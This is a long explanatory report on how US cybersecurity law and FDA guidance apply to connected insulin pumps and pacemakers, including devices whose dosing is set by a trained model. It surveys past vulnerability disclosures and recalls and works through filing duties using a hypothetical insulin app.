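# What the cybersecurity rules for connected insulin pumps and pacemakers require of medical devices with learned controllers

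## How connected pumps, pacemakers and learned controllers work

Insulin pumps and pacemakers are small computers that deliver treatment, and many current models exchange data by radio with phones, clinic equipment or the maker's servers. This link lets clinics monitor patients at home, but it also gives attackers a way to reach the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and regulators in the European Union therefore expect makers of connected devices to list each device's software components, take in reports of security flaws and supply patches.

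Those expectations developed around firmware, the software stored in a device to run its hardware, which changes only when the maker issues a new version. A learned controller, which is software that sets or adjusts a therapy using a model fitted to data, matches this pattern less closely because its maker may want to refit the model after more patients have used the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, whereas an AI-enabled device will probably change over its life.

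### The insulin loop

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that helps cells take up glucose from the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) warns that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Nobody can remove insulin from the body once a pump has delivered it.

An automated insulin delivery system works in a loop, which FDA's public explainer *What is the pancreas?* divides into four parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid around the cells and transmits an estimate of the blood glucose level. A control algorithm, which can run on the pump, a computer or a phone, calculates a dose from the readings. The pump delivers the dose. The fourth part is the patient, whose meals, exercise and metabolism keep changing the glucose level that the sensor measures next.

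DBLG2, an Android app from the French company Diabeloop, is a recent example. According to the FDA's (2025) clearance record, the app uses the sensor reading, the patient's settings and any meals or exercise the patient has announced to predict glucose up to five hours ahead. Every five minutes it calculates how much insulin the pump should deliver. It mostly raises or lowers the background ("basal") rate, and sometimes adds a small correction dose. Patients still have to confirm doses for meals, which is why the industry calls such systems "hybrid" closed loops. If the app loses contact with the sensor or the pump, the pump falls back to a preprogrammed background pattern.

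The company that writes the controller often makes none of the other parts. When the FDA cleared the iLet system from Beta Bionics, it cleared the pump and the dosing software as two devices, which work together with a separate sensor. The federal regulation for these controllers, which the software firm Innolitics reproduces in *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*, is written for this arrangement. The controller must authenticate the devices it pairs with, keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, record the commands it issues and the confirmations it receives, and have a mechanism for updating its software.

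Some products add a cloud server to the chain. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a glucose meter sends a reading over Bluetooth to a phone app, which forwards it over the internet to a model on a server. The server returns a dose, which the app displays or sends to a pump. An attacker who alters the reading at the meter, on the Bluetooth link or on the phone can change the dose without tampering with the server or the pump.

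### The pacemaker, its programmer and its home monitor

A pacemaker's control loop is much shorter and runs entirely inside the body, without a phone or server. The implant senses the heart's own electrical signal and runs a timer. Each natural beat restarts the timer, and if it runs out, the implant sends a pulse. At a minimum rate of 60 beats per minute, the timer lasts one second. The battery has to last for years, and replacing the implant means surgery, so designers limit computation and radio use.

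Two external devices communicate with the implant: the programmer and the home monitor. The programmer is a computer in the clinic that staff use to read stored data and change settings such as the minimum rate or pulse strength. Staff usually install new implant firmware through the programmer too, with the patient present. The home monitor is a bedside box or phone app that reads data from the implant and sends it to the manufacturer's server, where the clinic can view it. In most systems the monitor cannot change the therapy, but the manufacturer updates its software over a network, and it operates unsupervised in the patient's home.

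| What enters | Insulin loop | Pacemaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensor readings by radio; meals and exercise the patient types in | Heart signals sensed inside the body |
| Commands | Doses from controller to pump by radio; doses the patient orders by hand | Changes of settings from the programmer |
| Updates | New app versions and models over the internet; new pump firmware by phone or cable | Implant firmware through the programmer; programmer and monitor software over a network |

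### Firmware, hashes and signatures

A device that accepts updates must be able to tell the maker's files from anyone else's. The usual method starts with a cryptographic hash, a short value that a fixed calculation produces from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody has published a practical method for making two files with the same hash.

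The maker signs the hash of each update, because an attacker who replaces the file could also replace an unsigned hash. To create the signature, the maker computes the hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the maker. Each device carries the matching public key. When an update arrives, the device computes the file's hash, uses the public key to check the signature against it, and installs the file only if the check succeeds.

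Signing works as well for a file of model parameters as for ordinary code, because the calculation does not depend on what the bits mean. For the same reason, a valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. If someone has slipped false records into the training data, the maker may unknowingly sign a harmful model, and every device will accept it.

### Control rules, weights and training

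Most insulin controllers use one of two conventional methods. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) looks at the error $e$, the gap between measured glucose and the target, and sets the insulin rate $u$ from its present size, its accumulated past and its speed of change:

$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

Engineers choose the three constants, and a reviewer can work out by hand what the controller will do with a given history of readings. Model predictive control uses equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food. At each step the controller compares possible sequences of doses over the coming hours and picks the one that keeps predicted glucose closest to the target within set limits. It delivers only the first dose, then repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives.

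A neural network replaces the hand-written equations with a very flexible function $f_w(x)$. Here $x$ stands for recent readings, doses and meals, and $w$ for the weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. Training means searching for weights that make the predictions match the records. For a model that predicts glucose, that could mean minimizing

$$\sum_i \left(g_i - f_w(x_i)\right)^2$$

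where $g_i$ is the glucose level that actually followed situation $x_i$. A network can have thousands or millions of weights, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "stop insulin below 70". A programmer who fixes a bug in conventional code can point to the lines that changed. Retraining typically shifts nearly all the weights a little, and the only way to find out what the shift did is to test the model.

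Researchers draw the line between the two families differently. Venugopalan and colleagues count linear regression and model predictive control as traditional machine learning, and find that existing insulin systems use them. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) describe much the same products in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*. They write that insulin delivery systems on the market are not machine-learning-enabled, but note that some use model predictive control. For security, the label matters less than where the controller's parameters come from and who can change them after the sale.

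### How a model changes after sale

A locked model is the closest match to ordinary firmware. Its weights stay fixed until the maker releases a new version, so the maker can publish one hash that anyone can use to check that a given device runs the model the regulator reviewed.

In batch retraining, the manufacturer refits the model on new data at its own site and sends the result to devices as an update. The model is locked between updates, so hashes and signatures work as before. However, the evidence about its behavior becomes outdated, because the clinical and security tests in the original file describe weights that no patient uses any more. Retraining also allows patient data to affect the product through the training set.

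On-device adaptation changes a controller's parameters during use, based on one patient's data and without a new release from the maker. After a month, two phones that started with the same file will have different parameters. The signature still verifies the original file, but no hash the maker could have published will match the adapted parameters. Products such as DBLG2 already do this on a modest scale, using a "self-learning module" that adjusts the patient's algorithm parameters from past glucose and insulin records.

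### Which authorized devices contain a trained model

The FDA has authorized roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Very few provide anything like closed-loop therapy. In the edition of FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that covers decisions up to September 29, 2025, no entry carries QJI, the product code for automated insulin controllers, and none is a pacemaker. The closest devices in that edition advise on doses or monitor the heart. FDA updated the list on September 4, 2026, according to *CDRH New*, the news page of its device center.

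| Device | What it does | Method on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ (Tandem), SmartAdjust in Omnipod 5 (Insulet) | Commands an insulin pump | Model predictive control |
| Tidepool Loop | Commands an insulin pump | "Predictive control" |
| DBLG2 (Diabeloop) | Commands an insulin pump | "Predictive control" plus a self-learning module |
| DreaMed Advisor Pro, d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | On the FDA's AI list |
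| LINQ II with AccuRhythm AI (Medtronic), Assert-IQ with Merlin.net (Abbott) | Monitors heart rhythm, does not pace | On the FDA's AI list |

A device may use AI even if it is not on the FDA's list. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and warns that it is not comprehensive. The search may miss a device whose maker describes its software as "predictive control." Inclusion on the list also gives little information about how a device works. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 listed devices and had to guess the machine-learning technique in seven of them. The list includes at least one product that treats patients directly, an automated external defibrillator from Avive that the FDA approved in October 2022, so AI software is not used only for diagnosis.

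Clearance records provide a second check. Innolitics counts 20 authorizations under code QJI between December 2019 and April 2026. Six came after Mitra and colleagues published in June 2025, and five of those were for further versions or uses of established lines from Medtronic, Insulet and Tandem. The sixth was DBLG2. Its record describes predictive control and doesn't mention a neural network, but the device's self-learning module fits parameters to data, which makes DBLG2 a borderline learned controller. Diabeloop and Sequel Med Tech (2026) announced that they would build it into Sequel's twiist pump system and launch in the US in 2027, so American patients cannot use it in that form yet.

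As of late 2026, public evidence suggests that insulin controllers in which a trained neural network decides the dose are still research systems. GlucOS is an advanced example. Every five minutes, its core software sends the patient's recent readings and doses to a neural network. The network proposes a pump rate, and a simpler model limits how far the proposal can go. Venugopalan and colleagues deployed the system with seven people. The network controlled glucose better than the simple model in simulation and in real use, but the real-use comparison comes from one person. The deployment shows that such a controller can run outside a laboratory, but it was far too small to estimate how often the controller would fail across a large population.

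### Statutes, regulations and guidance

Three kinds of documents govern these devices in the US, with different legal force. A statute is a law that Congress passes, such as section 524B, which sets cybersecurity duties for internet-capable devices. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a statute, and it also binds makers. An example is 21 CFR 862.1356, which includes a secure pairing requirement for insulin controllers. Guidance, such as the FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law and what it recommends that makers put in their files. Guidance is not binding, so a maker may satisfy the statute in another way, but it should expect to have to explain its approach to the reviewer.

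### An example device

The example here is invented, because no product on the market has all the features that are hard to fit under the rules. It is a phone app with a learned insulin controller, for adults with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor made by a second company, runs a neural network on the phone and sends a dose command by Bluetooth to a pump made by a third. The network's weights are stored in a file separate from the rest of the app. The phone uploads readings, doses and meal entries to a server run by the app's maker. Every quarter, the maker retrains the network on the pooled records, tests it, signs the new weights and sends them to all users.

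The model is locked between quarterly releases, and nothing on the phone adjusts its weights to the individual patient. At 288 readings a day, each release makes about 26,000 dosing decisions per patient before the next one replaces it. From the outside, the app looks much like DBLG2, since it also runs on a five-minute cycle and depends on other companies' hardware. But the older firmware rules never had to cover a quarterly file of new weights.

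## The insulin pump and pacemaker cases behind the rules

Between 2008 and 2022, researchers found several insulin pumps and heart implants that could accept radio commands from unauthorized people. The flaws were in ordinary firmware and radio links, not in trained models. The cases matter for learned controllers because makers had to work out how to repair software in devices that were already keeping patients alive. Their remedies ranged from a three-minute update to replacing the pump.

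### A defibrillator in 2008, insulin pumps in 2011

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Halperin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, studied a model that reached the US market in 2003 and also worked as a pacemaker. They decoded part of the radio protocol that linked the device to the clinic's programmer, then sent it their own commands in the laboratory. According to slides by Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008), *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, Halperin's team could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off therapies and induce fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping properly.

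The study led to no recall. Its lasting contribution was to show why the problem is hard to fix. Encryption and identity checks drain an implant's battery, so Halperin and colleagues proposed defenses that draw no power from it. Access controls could also block an emergency team that has never met the patient but needs to reprogram the implant.

In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at a conference that he could send commands to his own insulin pump, and later that year Barnaby Jack demonstrated control of a Medtronic pump by radio. Medtronic did not recall the pumps until 2019. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) credited both men and the researcher Nathanael Paul in *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps* (2019).

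### Animas, 2016: a warning without a patch

The OneTouch Ping, from the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Animas, consisted of an insulin pump and a glucose meter that also served as its remote control. The two exchanged all their messages unencrypted, according to ICS-CERT (2016), the government team that then handled such advisories. Someone nearby could listen in and potentially imitate the remote.

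The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between researchers and manufacturers, notified the company on May 9, 2016 and published the flaw on October 4. The company said it had "no plans to release a firmware update", in a statement reproduced in CERT/CC's *Johnson & Johnson Affected* (2016). Worried patients could switch off the pump's radio, but then they had to enter their glucose readings by hand. The company sent letters to doctors and about 114,000 patients in the US and Canada, calling the probability of unauthorized access "extremely low". It knew of no attempted attacks. Experts quoted by Fortune (2016) believed that no manufacturer had sent patients such a warning about a cyber vulnerability before.

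The Animas insulin pump case was an early example of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw to the maker and the two agree when and how to publish it. Patients learned of the flaw and the workaround at the same time. The FDA's list of cybersecurity alerts omits the Animas pump, so it is an incomplete record of such cases.

### Abbott, 2017: the risk of the update itself

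The pacemaker flaws were disclosed very differently. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and worked with Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bet St. Jude's shares would fall. Publishing the flaws was part of the investment strategy, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. Patients therefore heard about the problem months before a fix existed.

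Abbott, which bought St. Jude in January 2017, dealt with the home monitor first. That month it released a patch that the bedside transmitter could install by itself over the network. The pacemakers took until August. The government's advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), describes three flaws:

- An attacker could get past the check that was meant to establish who was sending commands.
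- The implant put no limit on certain radio requests, so repeated requests could drain its battery.
- Two of the product families sent patient information unencrypted.

An attacker had to be highly skilled and near the patient. The new firmware restricted the commands that the pacemaker would accept by radio, added protection for the battery and stopped the unencrypted transmissions.

About 465,000 patients in the US had these pacemakers, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* puts the total at about 750,000.

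Each patient had to visit a clinic, where staff held a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the programmer sent the new firmware. During that time the pacemaker ran in backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute. Abbott's letter to doctors, *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), gave failure rates based on the company's experience with earlier firmware updates. Multiplying each rate by the number of devices gives the expected number of failures if every US patient had the update. The last column assumes that only a quarter did.

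| What goes wrong | Published rate | Expected in 465,000 updates | Expected in 116,250 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 | 187 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | 107 | 27 |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 | 3 or 4 |

These figures are estimates, not outcomes that Abbott reported. The rates come from earlier updates, and the smallest, 0.003%, is rounded. The unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.0035%, which corresponds to between 12 and 16 complete failures. Most of the expected failures are mild, because a device that reloads its old firmware still paces the heart and staff can try the update again.

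The risk of complete failure during the update, 0.003% or about 1 in 33,000, made the decision difficult. If nothing else counted, the update would be worthwhile only for a patient whose chance of an equally harmful attack over the remaining life of the implant was higher than that. Nobody could estimate that chance. The absence of known attacks suggested that it was low, but all the devices shared the flaw, so a method that worked on one might work on many. Update failures also happen in a clinic with staff present, while an attack could happen anywhere.

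Abbott and the FDA left the decision about the update to doctors and patients. Neither recommended removing the implants as a precaution. For patients who depended on the pacemaker for every heartbeat, Abbott suggested doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the device if necessary. A security engineer said in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* that doctors had little practice weighing cyber risks against clinical ones. Abbott would not say how many patients had received the update.

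*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* reports that in one study, 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, and the researchers observed no pacing failures. This is reassuring about common failures but is weak evidence about rare ones. It would take roughly 100,000 updates without a complete failure to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.003%. A forensic review, *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices*, mentions reported cases in which staff had trouble reading a pacemaker after a firmware update.

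The FDA approved the firmware on August 23, 2017 and treated the update as a recall, according to the agency text in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. A security flaw could therefore lead to a recall before anyone had been hurt. The delivery method also matters a great deal for a model that changes often. If the same pacemakers received a new release every quarter for five years, at the same failure rate, the expected number of complete failures would rise from 14 to 279.

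### MiniMed, 2019: pumps that could not take a fix

Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps communicated by radio with glucose meters, sensor transmitters and a USB stick for downloading data. According to CISA, the radio protocol did not properly check who was sending a message or whether the sender had permission, so someone nearby could change the settings, deliver extra insulin or stop delivery.

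Researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts publicized flaws in these pumps in August 2018. After months of talks with Medtronic and regulators produced no fix, they built a phone app to show that the flaw could kill, according to MassDevice. Medtronic began its recall on June 27, 2019. The recall covered 11 groups of models, some sold only outside the US, and the company had identified about 4,000 American patients who might be using one, CBS News reported.

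In its safety notice *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the FDA wrote that Medtronic "cannot update" the pumps to address the risk. In its announcement, carried in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA warns about potential cybersecurity concerns with certain Medtronic insulin pumps* (2019), the agency said that Medtronic could not "adequately" update them with any software or patch.

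The FDA gave no engineering reason, but the flaw suggests one. A pump can reject a stranger's commands only if it has code that checks the sender and a secret shared with genuine accessories. Adding these after sale would mean changing the pump's firmware, and probably every meter, transmitter and USB stick that communicates with it. Two of the model groups sold in the US were affected only up to a certain software version, so Medtronic had evidently built later units without the flaw, but it offered owners of the older ones a different pump rather than the newer software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020) lists the cause as "Device Design".

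Replacing the insulin pumps was a realistic remedy because they sit outside the body. A patient needs a prescription and some training to change pumps, but no surgery. Replacing an Abbott pacemaker required an operation, but unlike the pumps, the pacemakers could accept new firmware.

Even so, the vulnerable pumps did not disappear quickly. Some patients valued the open radio link because it let them connect a home-built dosing controller. The FDA had recommended replacing the pumps, but in January 2023 Medtronic told users in a second letter, *URGENT* (2023), that they did not have to do so and should follow a list of precautions. It discontinued the pumps that April. The FDA's record for one model still showed the recall as open in June 2026, seven years after it began.

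Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, used the case to urge manufacturers to monitor their products for vulnerabilities and disclose them proactively. If a flaw is in another company's pump and that pump cannot be fixed, a company that makes only a dosing app cannot remove the flaw by updating the app or its model.

### Other pump and implant cases up to 2026

Five more cases involved insulin pumps, heart implants or the equipment around them. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviewed every cybersecurity alert the FDA published from June 2013 to January 2025, including alerts about four of these cases.

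| Date | Device | Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Abbott implantable defibrillators | Unauthorized access by radio | New firmware, which also warned of a battery fault; some older devices could only have their radio turned off |
| August 2018, widened October 2021 | Medtronic remote controllers for MiniMed pumps | Unauthorized doses by radio | First, turn the remote feature off when not in use; later, stop using the remote |
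| October 2018 | Medtronic programmers for heart implants | No check that the connection was secure before downloading updates | Medtronic blocked the programmers from its update network |
| March 2019 | Medtronic implantable defibrillators | No encryption or check of the sender | Keep using the device, with home monitors only from the clinic |
| September 2022 | Medtronic MiniMed 600 pumps, including the 630G and 670G | Possible access while the pump is pairing with another device | Precautions for users |

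The October 2018 case most closely resembles the problem of updating a model, because the weakness was in how new software reached the device programmers and, from them, the implants. As a quick remedy, Medtronic closed the network route, so company representatives had to deliver updates by USB stick. That is workable for a few thousand clinics but would be far harder for an app that sends new weights to every patient's phone each quarter.

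Medtronic's 2018 warning about the remote controllers didn't reach everyone it was meant for, because the company notified only users whose pumps were under warranty, as it acknowledged in *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL*. Medtronic widened the recall in 2021, bringing the total to about 31,310 devices, the Star Tribune reported. The FDA put this recall in Class I, its most serious category, but put the recall of the pumps themselves in Class II.

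The April 2018 firmware update combined a security fix with one for batteries that could run down without warning. The American Hospital Association (2018) noted that the update covered some devices from a 2016 battery recall. This gave patients who weren't very worried about hackers another reason to accept it.

By September 2026 the FDA had added only one alert since the MiniMed 600 case. It concerned patient monitors, which display vital signs but do not deliver treatment.

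### Has an attack harmed a patient?

No attack on an insulin pump or heart implant is known to have injured or killed a patient. The FDA writes on its overview page, *Cybersecurity*, that it knows of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in any of the listed cases, and of no one deliberately targeting a specific device in clinical use. Menon's review reports the same for all 18 alerts but relies on the FDA for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Abbott in 2017 and Medtronic in 2023 also wrote that they had received no reports of attacks on the devices in question.

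This is good evidence that attacks are not common, but weaker evidence that none has ever happened. Low blood sugar is a familiar danger of insulin treatment, so a doctor who sees it has little reason to suspect an intruder, particularly if the pump cannot distinguish a stranger's command from the patient's. The FDA's readiness was also in doubt for part of this period. According to the American Hospital Association, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department found in 2018 that the agency's procedures for handling cybersecurity events in devices already on the market were insufficient.

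Faulty software, by contrast, has injured many pump users. In March 2023 Tandem released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that lets patients order doses from their pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down. Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries* reports at least 224 injured users. No attacker was involved. For a maker that plans to release a new model every quarter, a defect that testing missed in its own correctly signed and delivered update is a better documented danger than an attack.

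### From the cases to the 2022 statute

The FDA published its first cybersecurity alert in June 2013. It covered malware on hospital networks, fixed passwords and late security updates, and did not single out pumps or implants. In 2014 the agency issued guidance on what makers should put in premarket submissions, the files they send for permission to sell a device. In December 2016 it issued guidance on handling vulnerabilities after sale.

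Of the cases described here, only the defibrillator study and the 2011 pump demonstrations came early enough to influence the 2014 guidance. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, discussed both kinds of research when it recommended that the FDA pay more attention to information security in devices.

The St. Jude case cannot have been the origin of the FDA's 2016 guidance, because the agency had already published a draft in January 2016, months before MedSec and Muddy Waters went public. The FDA issued the final guidance two weeks before its first alert about St. Jude's devices, and the case may have affected the final text or made its publication more urgent.

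For the later rules, the FDA has given its own reasons. In the background section of its current guidance, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency cites four events or sets of flaws, and none is a pump or pacemaker case:

- WannaCry, ransomware that hit hospitals and medical devices around the world in 2017.
- URGENT/11, a set of 11 flaws in networking software that many devices contained, in some cases after the original vendor had stopped supporting it.
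- SweynTooth, a set of 12 flaws in Bluetooth Low Energy, a radio technology found in many kinds of device.
- A ransomware attack in 2020 that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. One of them died, though prosecutors concluded that her illness and not the delay was the cause.

All six cybersecurity alerts that the FDA issued between January 2017 and June 2019 concerned heart devices or insulin pumps. It issued nine more before Congress passed the statute in December 2022, of which five concerned software components that many makers shared and only one concerned an insulin pump. Hospital ransomware and shared components were the more recent problems when Congress acted.

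The duty to list software components probably owes most to these shared flaws. When one appears in a widely used library, a maker without a list has to search its products to find which ones contain it. Pacemakers also played some part. FDAnews' *Cardiac Devices Pose Cybersecurity Challenges, Study Finds* reports that in 2017 the security firm WhiteScope examined programming devices from the four biggest pacemaker makers and found thousands of outdated software libraries at every one. In January 2019 the FDA held a public workshop on a "Cybersecurity Bill of Materials", an early name for the software bill of materials, or SBOM. The timing suggests that the pacemaker study prompted the proposal, but does not establish it.

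The duties to accept vulnerability reports and supply patches fit the device cases more closely. The Animas and St. Jude cases showed how an agreed disclosure differs from a hostile one, and the MiniMed case showed what happens when a device cannot be patched. It is an inference that Congress had these cases in mind. President Biden signed section 524B into law on December 29, 2022. Since March 29, 2023, makers seeking permission to sell an internet-capable device have been legally required to plan for vulnerabilities, provide patches and list the software it contains.

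## Deciding whether the US rules apply and what must be filed

Section 524B applies when a company asks the FDA for permission to sell a cyber device. To count as one, a device must include software that the company validated, installed or authorized, have "the ability to connect to the internet", and have technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The company must also have validated, installed or authorized those features. None of these conditions depends on whether the device contains a trained model.

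The second condition, whether the device can connect to the internet, decides most cases. Nearly all modern devices contain software, and it is hard to think of one that can connect to the internet but could not be attacked.

### What counts as a connection

In its guidance of February 2026, the FDA counts any device that can connect to the internet by any means, whether or not the maker intended it to. Its reasoning is that if a connection is possible, someone may eventually make it. The agency lists features that it considers sufficient, and adds that the list is not exhaustive:

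- a connection to a network, a server or a cloud provider
- radio communication, including Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth and Bluetooth Low Energy
- magnetic induction, in which a coil in the clinic's programmer exchanges data with a coil in the implant
- hardware connectors that could lead to the internet, such as USB, Ethernet and serial ports

This reading is broad enough to include an implant that communicates only by a magnetic link, through a coil held against the chest. The implant cannot reach the internet by itself, but the programmer on the other side of the coil often can, as in the 2018 Medtronic case. A USB port also counts, even if a technician uses it only briefly for servicing.

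This is only the FDA's interpretation. A maker could argue that a serial port that works only with the company's own service tool gives no ability to connect to the internet, and a court might agree. But winning would gain the maker little, because the FDA recommends security documentation for every device that contains software, connected or not, and can weigh cybersecurity when it judges whether a device is safe and effective.

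### Three devices put to the test

The example device is the phone app with a learned insulin controller. The other two devices are a pacemaker whose recordings are classified by a model on a server, and a hospital insulin pump whose only connection is a USB port that a technician uses once a year to load new weights.

| | Insulin app | Pacemaker with server model | Pump with service port |
|---|---|---|---|
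| Software | The app | Implant firmware; the classifier on the server | Pump firmware |
| Connection | Internet and Bluetooth | Magnetic or radio link; network | USB |
| What could be vulnerable | Dose commands, uploads, updates | Programmer link, home monitor, server | Files loaded through the port |
| Cyber device? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the FDA's reading |

The rules clearly apply to the insulin app. Its maker did not install the phone's operating system, but the app itself is software, it uses the internet every day, and an attacker who could impersonate it could command the pump to deliver insulin.

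The pacemaker's maker first has to decide what counts as "the device". The implant is a cyber device on its own because it connects to the programmer. If classifying heart recordings is a medical purpose, the server software is a device too, and its network connection makes it a cyber device. If the software is not a device, the FDA would still treat it as part of the environment that the maker has to secure. The classifier is not a learned controller, because it does not set the pacing. A wrong result affects the heart only if a clinician acts on it, for example by changing the settings through the programmer. The maker's security analysis should still cover the whole path from the classifier to the heart, including the clinician's decision.

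Makers seem to go wrong most often with pumps that have a service port. Companies are "often surprised" by the depth of the FDA's questions about products that do not connect to the internet, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by lawyers who advise device makers. Its examples include products with a single USB port and products for which the agency had never asked for cybersecurity documents before. Such questions are fair for a learned controller, since a file on a USB stick can replace the model that decides the dose.

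### The submissions that trigger section 524B

The duties attach to a filing. Section 524B covers five types of premarket submission:

- **510(k):** the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- **De Novo:** the device is of a new type, with low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor.
- **PMA (premarket approval):** the maker of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, has to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence.
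- **PDP (product development protocol):** a rarely used alternative to a PMA, in which the maker and the FDA agree on the development plan in advance.
- **HDE (humanitarian device exemption):** the device treats or diagnoses a rare condition.

Section 524B also applies to special and abbreviated 510(k)s and to supplements to a PMA or an HDE. A maker that has to file because it is changing an existing device must therefore meet section 524B, even if the original device reached the market before the law took effect in March 2023. The FDA asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it generally includes algorithm changes that don't change the software's structure or connections.

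Section 524B does not cover an application to run a clinical trial, called an investigational device exemption (IDE), so a team that wants to test a neural-network controller on patients has no duties under it yet. The FDA still recommends that the team submit an SBOM and several security diagrams, and inform participants about cybersecurity risks in the consent form. Approval of the trial does not settle the security questions for the later marketing application.

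Some low-risk devices need no premarket submission at all. Section 524B does not reach them, although the FDA's recommendations do.

### What the maker must do

The statute sets three main duties. The table separates what the law requires from what the FDA recommends as a way of meeting it.

| Provision | The maker must | The FDA says the maker should |
|---|---|---|
| 524B(b)(1) | Submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after sale within a reasonable time, including coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Name the people responsible, the sources they watch, the timeline for patches and the speed at which updates can reach devices |
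| 524B(b)(2) | Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure; make updates and patches available | Support this with a threat model, risk assessment, security diagrams and test reports |
| 524B(b)(3) | Provide an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | Make it machine-readable and add each component's support status and end-of-support date |

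Congress also allowed the FDA to add requirements by regulation, but did not oblige it to do so.

The maker must supply updates on a regular cycle for known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but do not seriously threaten patients, and it must justify the cycle's length. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risk, meaning an unacceptable remaining risk of patient harm, it must supply an update as soon as possible, outside the cycle. The example maker could use its quarterly release as the regular cycle if it can justify three months for a device that doses insulin, but it could not hold a critical fix until the next retraining.

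The duty in (b)(2) extends to "related systems", which the FDA says include other elements that the manufacturer controls, such as the servers that distribute updates. The FDA does not mention servers that train models. But it would be odd if the duty covered the servers that send out a learned controller's weights and not the ones that create them, so the manufacturer should plan for it to cover both.

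Other companies control the glucose sensor and the insulin pump. According to the FDA, the assessment of related systems goes as far as needed to show that the device stays secure when it interacts with them. So the app's maker must consider what its own controller would do if the sensor sent false readings, but it does not have to repair another company's pump.

### What happens if the maker falls short

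The first risk is that the FDA refuses to authorize the device. The agency interprets the 2022 legislation to mean that reasonable assurance of cybersecurity can be part of its decision on safety and effectiveness. Its example is nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. The FDA might ask for more test data. If the data were inadequate, it would probably find that the software was not substantially equivalent to the older product, which would end the 510(k).

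A company can also face enforcement in court after authorization, because failing to meet any requirement of (b)(2) is a prohibited act under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA describes only (b)(2) violations this way, which suggests that it enforces the plan and SBOM requirements mainly during review. A company whose labeling omits important security information may also be charged with misbranding.

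### What the February 2026 guidance adds

Everything else in the guidance is a recommendation. The FDA expects the amount of documentation to grow with the cybersecurity risk. In its example, an unconnected thermometer needs little analysis, but the same thermometer needs much more if it feeds a safety-critical control loop. The glucose sensor in an automated insulin system feeds such a loop.

The agency judges the design against five objectives: authenticity, authorization, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update the device securely and in time. It notes that these can apply to devices containing AI. The recommended documents show how the maker has met them. The right-hand column of the table applies each one to the insulin app.

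| Recommended document | What it could contain for the insulin app |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Routes into the phone, Bluetooth links, update service and training server, assuming a hostile network |
| Cybersecurity risk assessment | How easily someone could exploit each weakness, and what would happen to the patient |
| Vulnerability and support assessment | Known flaws in each component, including the library that runs the neural network |
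| Assessment of unresolved anomalies | Whether an attacker could trigger a known defect on purpose |
| Architecture views | Diagrams of the whole system, the update path, the ways one attack could harm many patients, and individual uses such as sending a dose |
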